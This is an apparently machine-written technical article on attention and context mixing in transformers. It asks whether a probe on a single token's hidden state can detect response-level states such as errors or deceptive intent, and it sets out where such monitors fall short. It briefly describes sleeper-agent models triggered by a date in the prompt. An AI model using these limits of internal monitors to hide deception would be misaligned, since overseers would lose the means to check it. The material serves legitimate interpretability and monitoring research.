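# Context mixing by attention in late transformer layers, and whether single tokens reveal response-level states

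## How a token comes to hold information about the rest of the text

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a text as a row of small units called tokens and compute a long list of numbers for each one. One part of the computation, attention, lets the numbers for one token depend on other tokens in the text. Researchers call this context mixing. It allows a model to treat "bank" differently in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. It has also suggested a shortcut for monitoring models from the inside. If the numbers for each token already reflect the surrounding text, perhaps a property of the whole response, such as an error, a deceptive intent or an angry tone, could be read from any single token. Whether that follows depends on what attention does at each step and on what counts as reading a property from a token.

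### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space. For each token, the model looks up a vector called the embedding, which is the same wherever that token occurs. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at a token position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position and layer.

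A transformer's hidden states can be laid out as a grid, with the text running from left to right and the layers stacked from bottom to top. A 200-token response from a 40-layer model has 8,000 hidden states, and a claim about "what the model represents" is usually about a few of them. The late layers are roughly the top third to half of the stack, though researchers draw the line in different places.

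Layers add to the vectors rather than replacing them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running sum at each position the residual stream and described it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. They also suspected that models often set aside part of a token's stream for information about other tokens, so they disliked calling these vectors "embeddings" at every layer.

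After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A decoder uses these scores to pick one token, often by a weighted random draw, and appends it to the text. The process then repeats on the longer text.

### What an attention head computes

Each layer has two parts. One is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, so it cannot move anything between tokens. The other is a set of attention heads, and they do the moving. Take one head in layer $\ell$. It multiplies the hidden state $h_i^{\ell-1}$ at each position $i$ by three matrices that training has set, and gets a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query stands for the kind of information that would be useful at a position, the key for the kind on offer there, and the value for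 the content that the head will pass on. To update position $t$, the head compares the query at $t$ with the keys and turns the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i\Big) W_O .$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is another trained matrix that brings the result back to the size of the hidden state. The exponential step, called the softmax, makes the weights positive numbers that sum to one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, divides by $\sqrt{d}$ because long vectors tend to give large dot products, which push the softmax into a region where learning nearly stops.

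*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. The text is "refund order please", the vectors have two entries, and the head is updating the last position, where the query is (1, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.31 | (0.1, 0.8) |
| order | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.44 | (0.9, 0.2) |
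| please | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.25 | (0.3, 0.4) |

The weighted average of the values is about (0.50, 0.44), with three quarters of the weight on the two other words. The model multiplies this vector by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at "please".

The same example shows how much the result depends on the query. If the query is ten times longer, (10, 0), and everything else stays the same, the weight on "order" rises to about 97 percent, the weight on "refund" falls to about 3 percent, and the average becomes (0.88, 0.22), which is nearly a copy of the value at "order". The softmax gives some weight to every position the head may attend to, so every such token contributes something, though it may be too little for anything downstream to use. A head may also put most of its weight on an attention sink, a token that draws much attention but contributes almost nothing.

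A layer has many heads, each with its own matrices, and the original design had eight. Vaswani and colleagues described their outputs as joined end to end and then multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as letting each head work alone and adding up the results. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), and leaving out the rescaling steps called normalization, the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

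$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_j a_t^{\ell j} + m_t^{\ell},$$

where $a_t^{\ell j}$ is what head $j$ adds and $m_t^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note, one can unroll this all the way down, so that a late hidden state equals the token's own embedding plus everything that every head and every MLP has since added at that position. The token's own word never has to leave the sum.

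### Which tokens a position can draw on

The sums above stop at $i \le t$ because of the causal mask, which lets each position in a text-generating model attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model applies the mask by setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the three-word example, "order" can mix only two values, and "refund" has only its own. The weight of "refund" on itself is therefore 1 whatever its query, and its output before the final matrix is (0.1, 0.8).

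Not every transformer has this mask. BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018 for analyzing text rather than writing it, learns by filling in blanks, and each token attends to the whole text on both sides. The vector at the first word can in principle reflect a mistake in the last sentence. *BERT* (2018) notes that in a left-to-right model, the hidden states of individual tokens have no context from the right. The first word's hidden states in a text generator do not change when more text follows, so they cannot reflect a later mistake. Evidence about mixing in two-way models may not apply to a chatbot for this reason.

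Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a head at layer 3 can read earlier tokens only as they are represented at layer 3. On the grid, information therefore moves upward and to the right, never downward. If a model computes something in layer 30 at one token, no head in layer 10 at the next token can use it. The result can reach lower layers only through the text, when the model picks an output token and that token becomes new input.

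Some models also limit how far a head can attend. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes ModernBERT-large, a recent two-way model in which every third layer attends to the whole text and the others attend to a window of 128 tokens, 64 on each side. Successive local layers can still carry information beyond that window. A fact 300 tokens away needs five hops of up to 64 tokens each, or a single global layer. So not every layer in such models mixes the whole text, even where every token can end up with access to all of it.

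### The inference from mixing to reading

There is a good case for reading a response from one token. Attention mixes context at every layer, and the mixing compounds because a head in layer 10 draws on vectors that nine layers have already mixed. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers put into it unless something cancels it. It is also the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. A state that shapes the response must therefore be in the residual stream.

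According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), layers cannot add to the total information held across all positions, but this limit does not apply to any single position. A later layer can gather information that was scattered over many tokens, so the information available at one position may grow with depth. This favors the late layers, which build on the gathering done by all the earlier ones.

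The best argument that a single token carries information about the whole response probably comes from how models generate text. Every token in a response except the last was once the final token of the text so far, and its top-layer hidden state alone then determined the scores for the next token. If the model is in the middle of a lie, whatever makes the next word part of the lie must have been in that vector. Since this is true at each step, each late-layer hidden state should carry the state of the response.

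Most of these premises describe the architecture, so there is little reason to dispute them. Evidence is still needed that information which can reach a position actually does. The model's need to predict the next word guarantees only that a position holds as much of the state as that word requires, and many words require none of it. For example, honest and dishonest replies will both tend to continue "as soon as" with "possible". The mixing also cannot be complete. If every token ended up with the same blend, a condition theorists call rank collapse, the model could not predict different words at different positions.

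### Retrievable, decodable, persistently encoded

The word "carry" also covers several claims of very different strength. Suppose an order slip says the guest must not have nuts, and the cook pins it above the stove. The restriction is retrievable throughout the meal because the cook can check the slip at any time, even when nothing the cook is thinking or doing reflects it. In a transformer, the slip corresponds to the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model stores and which later positions can attend to.

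Older recurrent networks computed each hidden state from the previous hidden state and the current input, so anything the network would need later had to pass through every step in between. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence, so a transformer doesn't have to carry information forward this way. It can be perfectly consistent over a long response and still retrieve the relevant fact only when a word depends on it.

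Now suppose someone watches the cook. They can infer the restriction when the cook passes over the walnut oil and takes the sunflower oil, but not while the cook is chopping an onion. Similarly, in a language model, a state is decodable at a given token if a classifier can identify it from the hidden state at that position.

The strongest claim is that a state is persistently encoded, meaning that one fixed readout finds it at every position for as long as the state holds. Suppose a cook puts on a red apron for every nut-free order and keeps it on until the plate goes out. An observer could then tell at any moment of the evening whether the cook is working on a nut-free order by checking for the apron.

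A state can be decodable at every position without being persistent. Separate classifiers trained for separate positions could all succeed on a model that has no signal common to those positions. Using one detector on any token requires persistence, but reading a well-chosen token requires only decodability there. If the information is only retrievable, an outside observer cannot read it from the token under inspection.

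*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives models texts in which the state of some boxes changes several times. It tests whether the hidden states are updated with each change as the text proceeds, or whether the model works out the state of one box at the end, when a question names that box.

### What kind of state

Whether a token can hold information about a state also depends on when the state arises. The prompt fixes some states before the response begins, as when it instructs the model to deceive the user. The same is true of the "sleeper agent" models that Barez and colleagues discuss, which behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follow a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. Every response token comes after the deciding fact, so the causal mask doesn't prevent any of them from attending to it, and the state could at least persist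 from the first word on.

Other states develop as the model writes. A reply may grow irritable over several sentences, or a calculation may go wrong in its fourth line. The first three lines contain no error, so a detector should not flag them. Tests of such states need a label for each sentence or token, because a single label for the whole response would mark the correct lines as faulty too.

Some labels, such as whether the final answer is correct, can be assigned only after the response is over. An early hidden state can hold at most a forecast of these labels. For example, it may reflect that the question is hard, and hard questions more often get wrong answers. Since the decoder may draw tokens at random, the same opening can lead to a correct answer in one run and a wrong one in the next, even though the hidden states over that opening are identical in both. A classifier that predicts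 correctness from the fifth token may be useful, but it is predicting an error rather than detecting one.

### How researchers take a reading

Researchers usually look for information in hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from them. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the entries of one hidden state $h$ plus a constant, and converts the result to a probability. Training fits $w$ and $b$ to labeled examples. A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between the average hidden states for two labels.

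A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can use. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that information, and a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the label. Angry replies contain more exclamation marks, for example, so a probe for anger applied at an exclamation mark may be detecting the punctuation. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does. A more direct test for claims about position is to train the probe at one set of tokens and apply it, unchanged, at others.

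Many detectors use pooling, which combines hidden states or probe scores from many tokens into one, instead of relying on a single token. They may use the mean, the maximum or a set of learned weights. Suppose a probe gives five tokens the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.26. A detector built on the maximum would flag this response even though four of the five scores are low. A pooled detector can therefore perform well when only one token in five, or in five hundred, carries the signal. Using the maximum also creates more chances for a false alarm in a long response than in a short one.

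The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe can reach a fairly high AUROC without reading the response. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time. A probe that only separates the easy questions from the hard ones, before the model starts writing, will score a random correct answer above a random wrong one in 64 percent of pairs and tie in 32 percent. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC for correctness is 0.80.

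"Trajectory" has two senses in this literature. A depth trajectory follows one token's hidden state from the first layer to the last, as Beckmann and Queloz do when they explain the transformer by tracing a single token. It is continuous by construction, because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives from the layer below. A sequence trajectory stays at a fixed layer and follows the hidden state, or a probe's score, from token to token. The linguist Jeffrey Elman drew sequence trajectories in 1991 for a recurrent network that read sentences word by word, computing each state partly from the previous one. In a transformer, every position starts from its own token's embedding, and the hidden state at one position does not become the next position's state at the same layer. The architecture therefore does not require a sequence trajectory to be smooth, so whether it is smooth has to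 be measured.

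## What theory allows and what it rules out

Proofs can partly settle whether a response can be read from one token. Some show that a transformer with the right weights could write information about a whole text into the vector at every position. These proofs don't establish whether training ever produces such weights. Impossibility proofs are more useful to anyone building a monitor, because they apply to every trained model that meets their assumptions.

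### Labeling each token with its context

A contextual mapping is about the most complete mixing one could ask of a transformer. It gives each token a vector that identifies both the token and the text it belongs to. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, define it for a finite collection of texts. Write $q(X)_k$ for the vector that the mapping gives to the token at position $k$ of text $X$. All these vectors must be shorter than some fixed length, and for positions $k$ and $l$ in texts $X$ and $X'$,

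$$\lVert q(X)_k - q(X')_l \rVert > \delta$$

whenever the two tokens differ or the two texts contain different sets of tokens. Kajitsuka and Sato call the vectors context ids. The word "refund" would have one id in a complaint and another in a thank-you note, and so would every other word that the two texts share.

Earlier proofs needed very deep networks. In 2019 Yun and colleagues used a number of attention layers that grows exponentially with the embedding size, and in 2023 Kim and colleagues reduced this to $2n$ layers for texts of $n$ tokens. Both treated the softmax as an approximation to the hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that one layer of softmax attention can be a contextual mapping, even with a single head, and that this is impossible with hardmax attention.

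Suppose each token is a single number that serves as both its score and its value. One text consists of the numbers 3 and 2, the other of 3 and 1. A hardmax head returns 3 for both texts. A softmax head gives the number 3 a weight of 0.73 in the first text and 0.88 in the second, so it returns weighted averages of 2.73 and 2.76. These differ because softmax also gives some weight to the smaller number. The average can therefore identify the text, and adding a suitable multiple of it to each token's vector produces the context ids.

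The theorem assumes that every token attends to the whole text and that no token occurs twice. The ids also ignore word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same ids. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to the causal mask. It adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, which distinguishes repeated occurrences of a word and brings in word order. Under the mask, a head averages two numbers at the second position and five at the fifth, so the paper also proves that averages over lists of different lengths remain distinct. An id can cover only the text up to its own position.

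The quantities in these proofs are far from those in a working model. For a vocabulary of nine tokens, whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and texts of three tokens, Kajitsuka and Sato's formula guarantees only a gap $\delta$ of roughly $10^{-113{,}000}$, though the actual gap may be far larger. 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number below about $10^{-45}$. Jiao and colleagues use a single layer to reproduce the right next-word probabilities after every possible text, but its width is on the order of $|V|^{n+1}$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of ten tokens, that is about $5 \times 10^{51}$, while real models have widths in the thousands or tens of thousands. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$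 Targets* (2026) uses narrow layers, but it repeats a block of them $n-1$ times.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that in decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots, different texts produce different vectors at the last token. If that is right, the vector identifies the text exactly. The vector at each earlier token would also identify the text up to that point, because that token is the last one in that shorter text.

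Even so, a vector can identify a text without making its properties readable, just as a library's accession number identifies a book without showing whether it has a sad ending. Kajitsuka and Sato's transformers use a feed-forward network to map each memorized id to the right output. A linear probe can't store such a mapping, and the mapping wouldn't help with texts that aren't in it. If vectors identify texts, then every property that the text so far determines is present at every position in some form, including properties that no probe will ever find. Monitoring depends on whether texts that share a property also have something in common in their vectors, and the theorems don't address this.

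### Passing a state from token to token

Suppose a response grows a little more irritable with each sentence. A recurrent network could track this by storing a level of irritation and updating it at each token. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) shows why a transformer has trouble doing the same.

Let $s_m$ be the state after $m$ updates, and suppose the embedding at the first position already holds $s_0$. In layer 1, a head at the next position can attend to $s_0$ and compute $s_1$. Computing $s_2$ at the position after that requires $s_1$, but heads in layer 1 can only attend to the embeddings, so $s_2$ can't be computed before layer 2. In general, $s_m$ appears no earlier than layer $m$. A 40-layer model can therefore make at most 40 updates of this kind. If every token brings an update, the model reaches that limit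 a fifth of the way through a 200-token response. The derivation leaves out the MLPs, which doesn't affect the result because they don't move information between positions.

Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a counting task. The model sees up to 20 items followed by a trigger, then must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. Recurrent networks trained on this task kept a count in their hidden state that rose with each item and fell with each response. To test whether the transformers did the same, the researchers replaced the hidden state after the first layer at one position with one from another sequence. If that state had held a running count, the model should have stopped where the other sequence required. It stopped where the original sequence required in 96 percent of trials, and in 95 percent in a variant with filler tokens, where a model cannot use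 position as a stand-in for the count. The transformers recomputed the count at each step from all the tokens so far.

Two layers leave little room for any other solution, so the experiment is better evidence of what shallow models must do than of what deep ones tend to do. The bound also applies only when each state can be computed solely from the one before it. Many updates can be combined without knowing the current state. Two left turns, for example, make an about-face whatever the starting direction, so a model could combine neighboring pairs of turns in one layer and pairs of pairs in the next, handling eight turns in three layers. Grant and colleagues mention another way around the bound, in which the model writes the state into its own text, as it does when it reasons step by step. The first layer then receives the state as an ordinary token.

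The bound hardly matters for a state that the prompt fixes. An instruction to deceive the user is one attention step away from every token of the response, so attention can retrieve it independently at each token. If one fixed readout detects a state at all 200 tokens of a response, a chain of updates from each token to the next is therefore an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, all the tokens draw on the same earlier text.

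### How far a layer reaches

That single step is available only if the layer attends to the whole text. In a layer with a local attention window of $w$ tokens, position $t$ can attend only to positions $t-w+1$ to $t$, and information from further back has to be relayed through intermediate positions over several layers. If a model has only ten layers, all with a window of 128, information from an instruction 2,000 tokens back cannot reach position $t$. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, calls this problem under-reaching, a term from research on graph neural networks, which pass information between linked nodes much as attention passes it between tokens.

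Most designs with windowed attention also use global attention, either in some layers or in some heads of each layer. In *LoGo*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) let the choice depend on the token. In each layer, a trained gate selects which tokens can attend to the full text, with the share set at one half, and the rest attend only to their last 128 tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, this model did better than a similar one with full attention for every token, and it was clearly better at retrieving facts from far back in the text.

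This result bears on persistent encoding because withholding distant context from half the tokens should have hurt prediction if every token had to attend to that context in every layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that words in a fixed phrase are often predictable from their neighbors, whereas a token involved in long-range retrieval needs the full text. But the gate works separately in each layer, so a token without full access in one layer may get it in another or pick up distant information from a neighbor. The result makes it less likely that every token needs fresh access to the whole text, but it doesn't show that some tokens lack it.

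### What repeated averaging does

Attention outputs are weighted averages, and repeatedly averaging the same numbers tends to make them equal. A three-token example illustrates this under the causal mask. Each position gives equal weight to every position it may attend to, with no residual connections, MLPs or trained matrices. If one token starts with the value 1 and the other two with 0, the resulting values show how far that token's content spreads.

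| Rounds of averaging | Token 1's share at positions 1, 2, 3 | Token 2's share | Token 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.33 | 0, 0.5, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 0.75, 0.61 | 0, 0.25, 0.28 | 0, 0, 0.11 |
| 3 | 1, 0.88, 0.79 | 0, 0.13, 0.18 | 0, 0, 0.04 |

In the second round, for example, the third position averages token 1's shares of 1, 0.5 and 0.33 to get 0.61. After ten rounds, token 1 makes up 99.8 percent of the third position. The first position never changes because it attends only to itself, while every other position takes in a little more of it each round. Token 1 eventually dominates even with unequal weights, as long as every position always gives the first one at least some minimum weight.

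In a two-way model, one round of equal attention would give all three positions the same average, with a third of each token in it, so any position might reveal something about the whole text. Under the causal mask, however, complete mixing would fill every position with the first token. In many models this token is a fixed marker for the start of the text, and its hidden states are the same whatever follows. In those models, a probe would find the same vector at every position, with no information about the response.

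This is rank collapse, called oversmoothing in work on graph networks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues measure it in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) by how far the vectors at all positions lie from their average. In 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved the classic result that a stack of attention layers without residual connections collapses at a doubly exponential rate. Each layer multiplies the number of decimal places to which the vectors agree by some factor, whereas under ordinary exponential convergence it would add a fixed number of places. Wu and colleagues extended the analysis to the causal mask in 2024.

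Attention also has to spread out when a text grows long enough, because one token's score can exceed the others by only a limited amount. Veličković and colleagues showed this in 2024, as Barbero and colleagues recount. For example, if the relevant token scores 5 points above the rest after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, it gets 60 percent of the weight among 100 tokens but only 1.5 percent among 10,000.

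### Why collapse is not inevitable

Working language models predict different words at different positions, so something must counteract the collapse. Lee describes the residual stream as reinforcing each token with its own representation after every round of mixing. A residual connection that keeps half of the old value and takes the other half from the average slows the collapse but does not prevent it. In the three-token example, token 3 still makes up 30 percent of its own position after three rounds, compared with 4 percent without the residual connection, but its share falls below 2 percent after ten rounds.

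Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that whether attention makes tokens more alike depends on the value and output matrices, which the averaging example leaves out. Suppose three tokens have values 1, 0 and 0 in a two-way model with equal attention, so that their average is 0.33. If each layer adds half of the current average to every token, the differences between tokens stay the same while the part they share grows by half. After ten layers the values are 19.9, 18.9 and 18.9, which are nearly equal in relative terms. If the trained matrices flip the sign, so that each layer subtracts half of the average, the same attention weights sharpen the contrast between tokens, because the shared part shrinks towards zero and the values approach 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33.

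In the general case, the update multiplies each component of the hidden states by $1 + \lambda^H \lambda^A$. $\lambda^A$ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix (a factor by which it stretches or shrinks some pattern across tokens), and $\lambda^H$ is an eigenvalue of the combined value and output matrices. The component with the largest factor dominates after many layers. The hidden states all become equal only if the dominant component is the one that all tokens share.

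This analysis uses the same weights in every layer and leaves out MLPs and normalization. It also assumes that every attention weight is positive, which excludes the causal mask. MLPs probably help keep tokens distinct. They can enlarge a small difference between tokens but cannot restore one that has vanished, since equal inputs give equal outputs. The role of normalization is less clear. Dovonon and colleagues found that the sign of its weights affects how strongly the eigenvalues influence smoothing, and they cite work that attributes the collapse to normalization.

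They also measured smoothing in trained models. In four vision models trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the vectors grew more alike with depth. In a smaller vision model they grew less alike, and in a version of BERT the similarity went up and down. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) trained one of the same ImageNet architectures themselves and found that the similarity between its tokens stayed low at every layer. So the architecture alone doesn't determine whether tokens grow more alike, and the way a model is trained seems to matter. However, none of these models generates text.

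Zhang and Papyan also ask whether smoothing is bad. They replaced some attention heads with heads that output the difference between a token and its attention-weighted average, which gives the model direct control over how much the tokens of a sequence differ. Image classifiers with these heads made the tokens within an image more alike, and their accuracy improved, from 75.1 to 77.0 percent on one benchmark. Language models also improved slightly, and their tokens came to vary along fewer directions. But Zhang and Papyan did not expect the tokens of a text to collapse completely, because each token's label is the word that comes next, whereas all the patches of a cat picture share the label "cat".

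Training an image classifier rewards tokens for carrying the same information about the whole image, but training a language model to predict the next word has no comparable reward for information about the whole response. Tokens may still come to share a response-level state when it helps predict many different next words, which is more likely for the tone of a reply than for an arithmetic slip in its fourth line.

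### Attention sinks as a brake

Trained text generators also appear to limit mixing by attending to the first token, the same token that dominates in the averaging example. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, puts almost 80 percent of its attention on the first token. This need not cause collapse, because the first token is an attention sink. Its value vectors are very short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

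One attention head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, is active at only a few tokens. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply and makes a large change to the residual stream. Otherwise it attends to the start marker and changes the residual stream very little. If the heads that carry information about deception or tone behave the same way, that information will reach only some tokens.

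Barbero and colleagues explain sinks with a bound on how strongly the late vector at one position can depend on an earlier token:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t^{L}}{\partial h_i^{0}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{routes } i \to t} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)} .$$

The left side measures how much the hidden state at position $t$ after the last layer $L$ changes when the embedding at position $i$ changes slightly. A route starts at position $i$ and, in each layer, either stays in place or moves to a later position, until it reaches $t$. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight on one step of the route, summed over heads and adjusted for the residual connection when the route stays in place. $C$ limits how much a single layer can magnify a change.

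The mask gives early tokens more routes to a late position than recent tokens. With three layers, 55 routes lead from the first token to the tenth position and only three lead from the ninth. This is part of what researchers call over-squashing, in which information from a growing number of tokens has to fit into a hidden state of fixed size. A sink weakens all the routes that don't pass through it. If a head puts 80 percent of its weight on the sink, only 20 percent is left for all the other tokens, and a route that takes three steps through such heads while avoiding the sink has a weight of at most 0.008. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, but in a real model changing one token can also change the attention weights of later tokens, so the formula is an approximation.

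If sinks limit mixing, deeper models and models that handle longer texts should need more of them. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that on average give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention rises from 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. The models developed almost no sinks when trained only on short pieces and many when trained on longer ones.

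The researchers tested the effect on mixing more directly by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how much the vectors at other positions changed. They changed much more when the prompt had no start marker. Some of this increase may have occurred because removing the marker damaged the model, rather than because the marker normally limits mixing. When the researchers removed the marker from a small model that had always had one in training, its prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, and it could hardly predict text at all. The pattern across model sizes and text lengths doesn't have this problem, but it would also fit other explanations of why large models leave many heads idle.

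A late hidden state in a large model has therefore passed through many layers in which most heads added little to it. Only measurements on trained models can show whether it nevertheless contains a lot of context.

### Responses that begin alike

In a text generator with a causal mask, later text cannot alter earlier hidden states, whatever the model's weights are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is why a model can store the keys and values of past tokens and reuse them at every step.

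Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, with random sampling, and gets it right 70 times. At the last token of the prompt, all 100 runs have the same hidden state in every layer, apart from rounding errors. The random draws that separate right answers from wrong ones happen later, outside the network. Any probe at this token, however complex, must therefore give all 100 responses the same score. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect response is a tie, so the AUROC within this prompt is exactly 0.5.

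A probe can estimate at most the error rate there, which is 30 percent for this question. Such an estimate can look impressive over a mixed set of questions. The probe described earlier reached an AUROC of 0.80 by telling easy questions from hard ones, but it would score 0.5 on repeated answers to any one question.

The same argument applies to any opening that two responses share, and the limit loosens as the texts diverge. Suppose that by token 20 the model has chosen between two methods for the question above. It picks method A two times out of three, and it is right 90 percent of the time with A and 30 percent with B, so its overall accuracy is still 70 percent. A probe at token 20 can now output 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the method, which raises its AUROC within the prompt from 0.5 to 0.82. This doesn't require an internal signal that the model has made a mistake, since the choice of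 method is visible in the text.

The same limit applies to deception that varies between runs. If a model lies in 30 of 100 responses to the same prompt, no hidden state at a prompt token can predict which 30. If the prompt orders the model to lie and it always does, there are no honest responses to distinguish from the lies, and the limit doesn't prevent a probe from detecting the order at the last prompt token or any later token.

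The limit does not apply to a bidirectional model that reads the finished response. An autoregressive model can also take in the whole response if a question follows it, such as whether the answer was correct. The question's tokens can attend to everything before them, but adding them does not change the hidden states at the response's own tokens.

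## How much context trained models mix in, layer by layer

Attention weights have several faults as a measure of context mixing, and each of the measures that replaced them corrects some of these faults. A head's weights sum to one and are easy to plot as a map of which token attends to which. Many early studies of BERT treated such maps as a record of how much each word had contributed to the others.

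### Why attention weights mislead

An attention weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote what a head adds at position $t$ as

$$\sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, f(h_i),$$

where $f(h_i)$ is the value vector of token $i$ after multiplication by $W_O$. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10 adds one of length 1. The second token contributes more than twice as much with an eighth of the weight.

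BERT puts very high attention weights on the separator token that ends each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vector $f(h_i)$ tends to be short where these weights are high, so the separator works as an attention sink. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 at separators and −0.06 at ordinary words. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that did not show up in the weights.

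Another fault of attention weights is that they connect positions rather than words, and in deep layers the vector at each position already mixes information from other positions. *Attention Basin* (2025) used attention weights from different layers to choose where in a prompt to place the most important document. Weights from shallow layers consistently worked better than those from deep layers.

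In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output when a text has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT). For example, if the third of three tokens has a value vector halfway between the other two, the weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) give the same average. Brunner and colleagues therefore removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the remainder effective attention. BERT's peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention.

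### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words. They trained a six-layer bidirectional transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They suggested that the hidden states at that depth may all carry similar information, which is close to the idea that any single token could reveal the response-level state. But almost uniform weights are weak evidence for that idea, and this model had to produce only one label per input, like an image classifier.

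Their main method, attention rollout, averages the weights of all heads in layer $\ell$ into a matrix $W^{\ell}$, adds the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A^{\ell} = 0.5\,W^{\ell} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{\ell} = A^{\ell} A^{\ell-1} \cdots A^{1}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each token's copy of itself. The entry $R^{\ell}_{t,i}$ is the sum of the weights of all routes from input token $i$ to position $t$, similar to the sum in the bound by Barbero and colleagues. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from a word to a hidden state.

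"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested the scores by replacing input words one at a time with an "unknown" token and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. At the top layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow had almost no advantage in a small BERT variant that classifies movie reviews, where all three methods' correlations with input gradients were between 0.08 and 0.14.

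Rollout leaves out the lengths of the value vectors and the MLPs, and it gives attention and the residual connection a fixed weight of one half each. In a 12-layer model that attends equally to all 100 tokens of a text, rollout attributes 1.02 percent of a token's final vector to that token's own input and 1.00 percent to each of the other inputs. Because the weights are fixed, rollout would show this nearly complete mixing even if the attention outputs were tiny.

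Under a causal mask, rollout also favors the first tokens, for the same reason they dominate in repeated averaging. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before using rollout on text generators. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) still applied the basic formula to six instruction-tuned text generators, including Llama 3.1 8B, as one of several ways to detect hallucinations.

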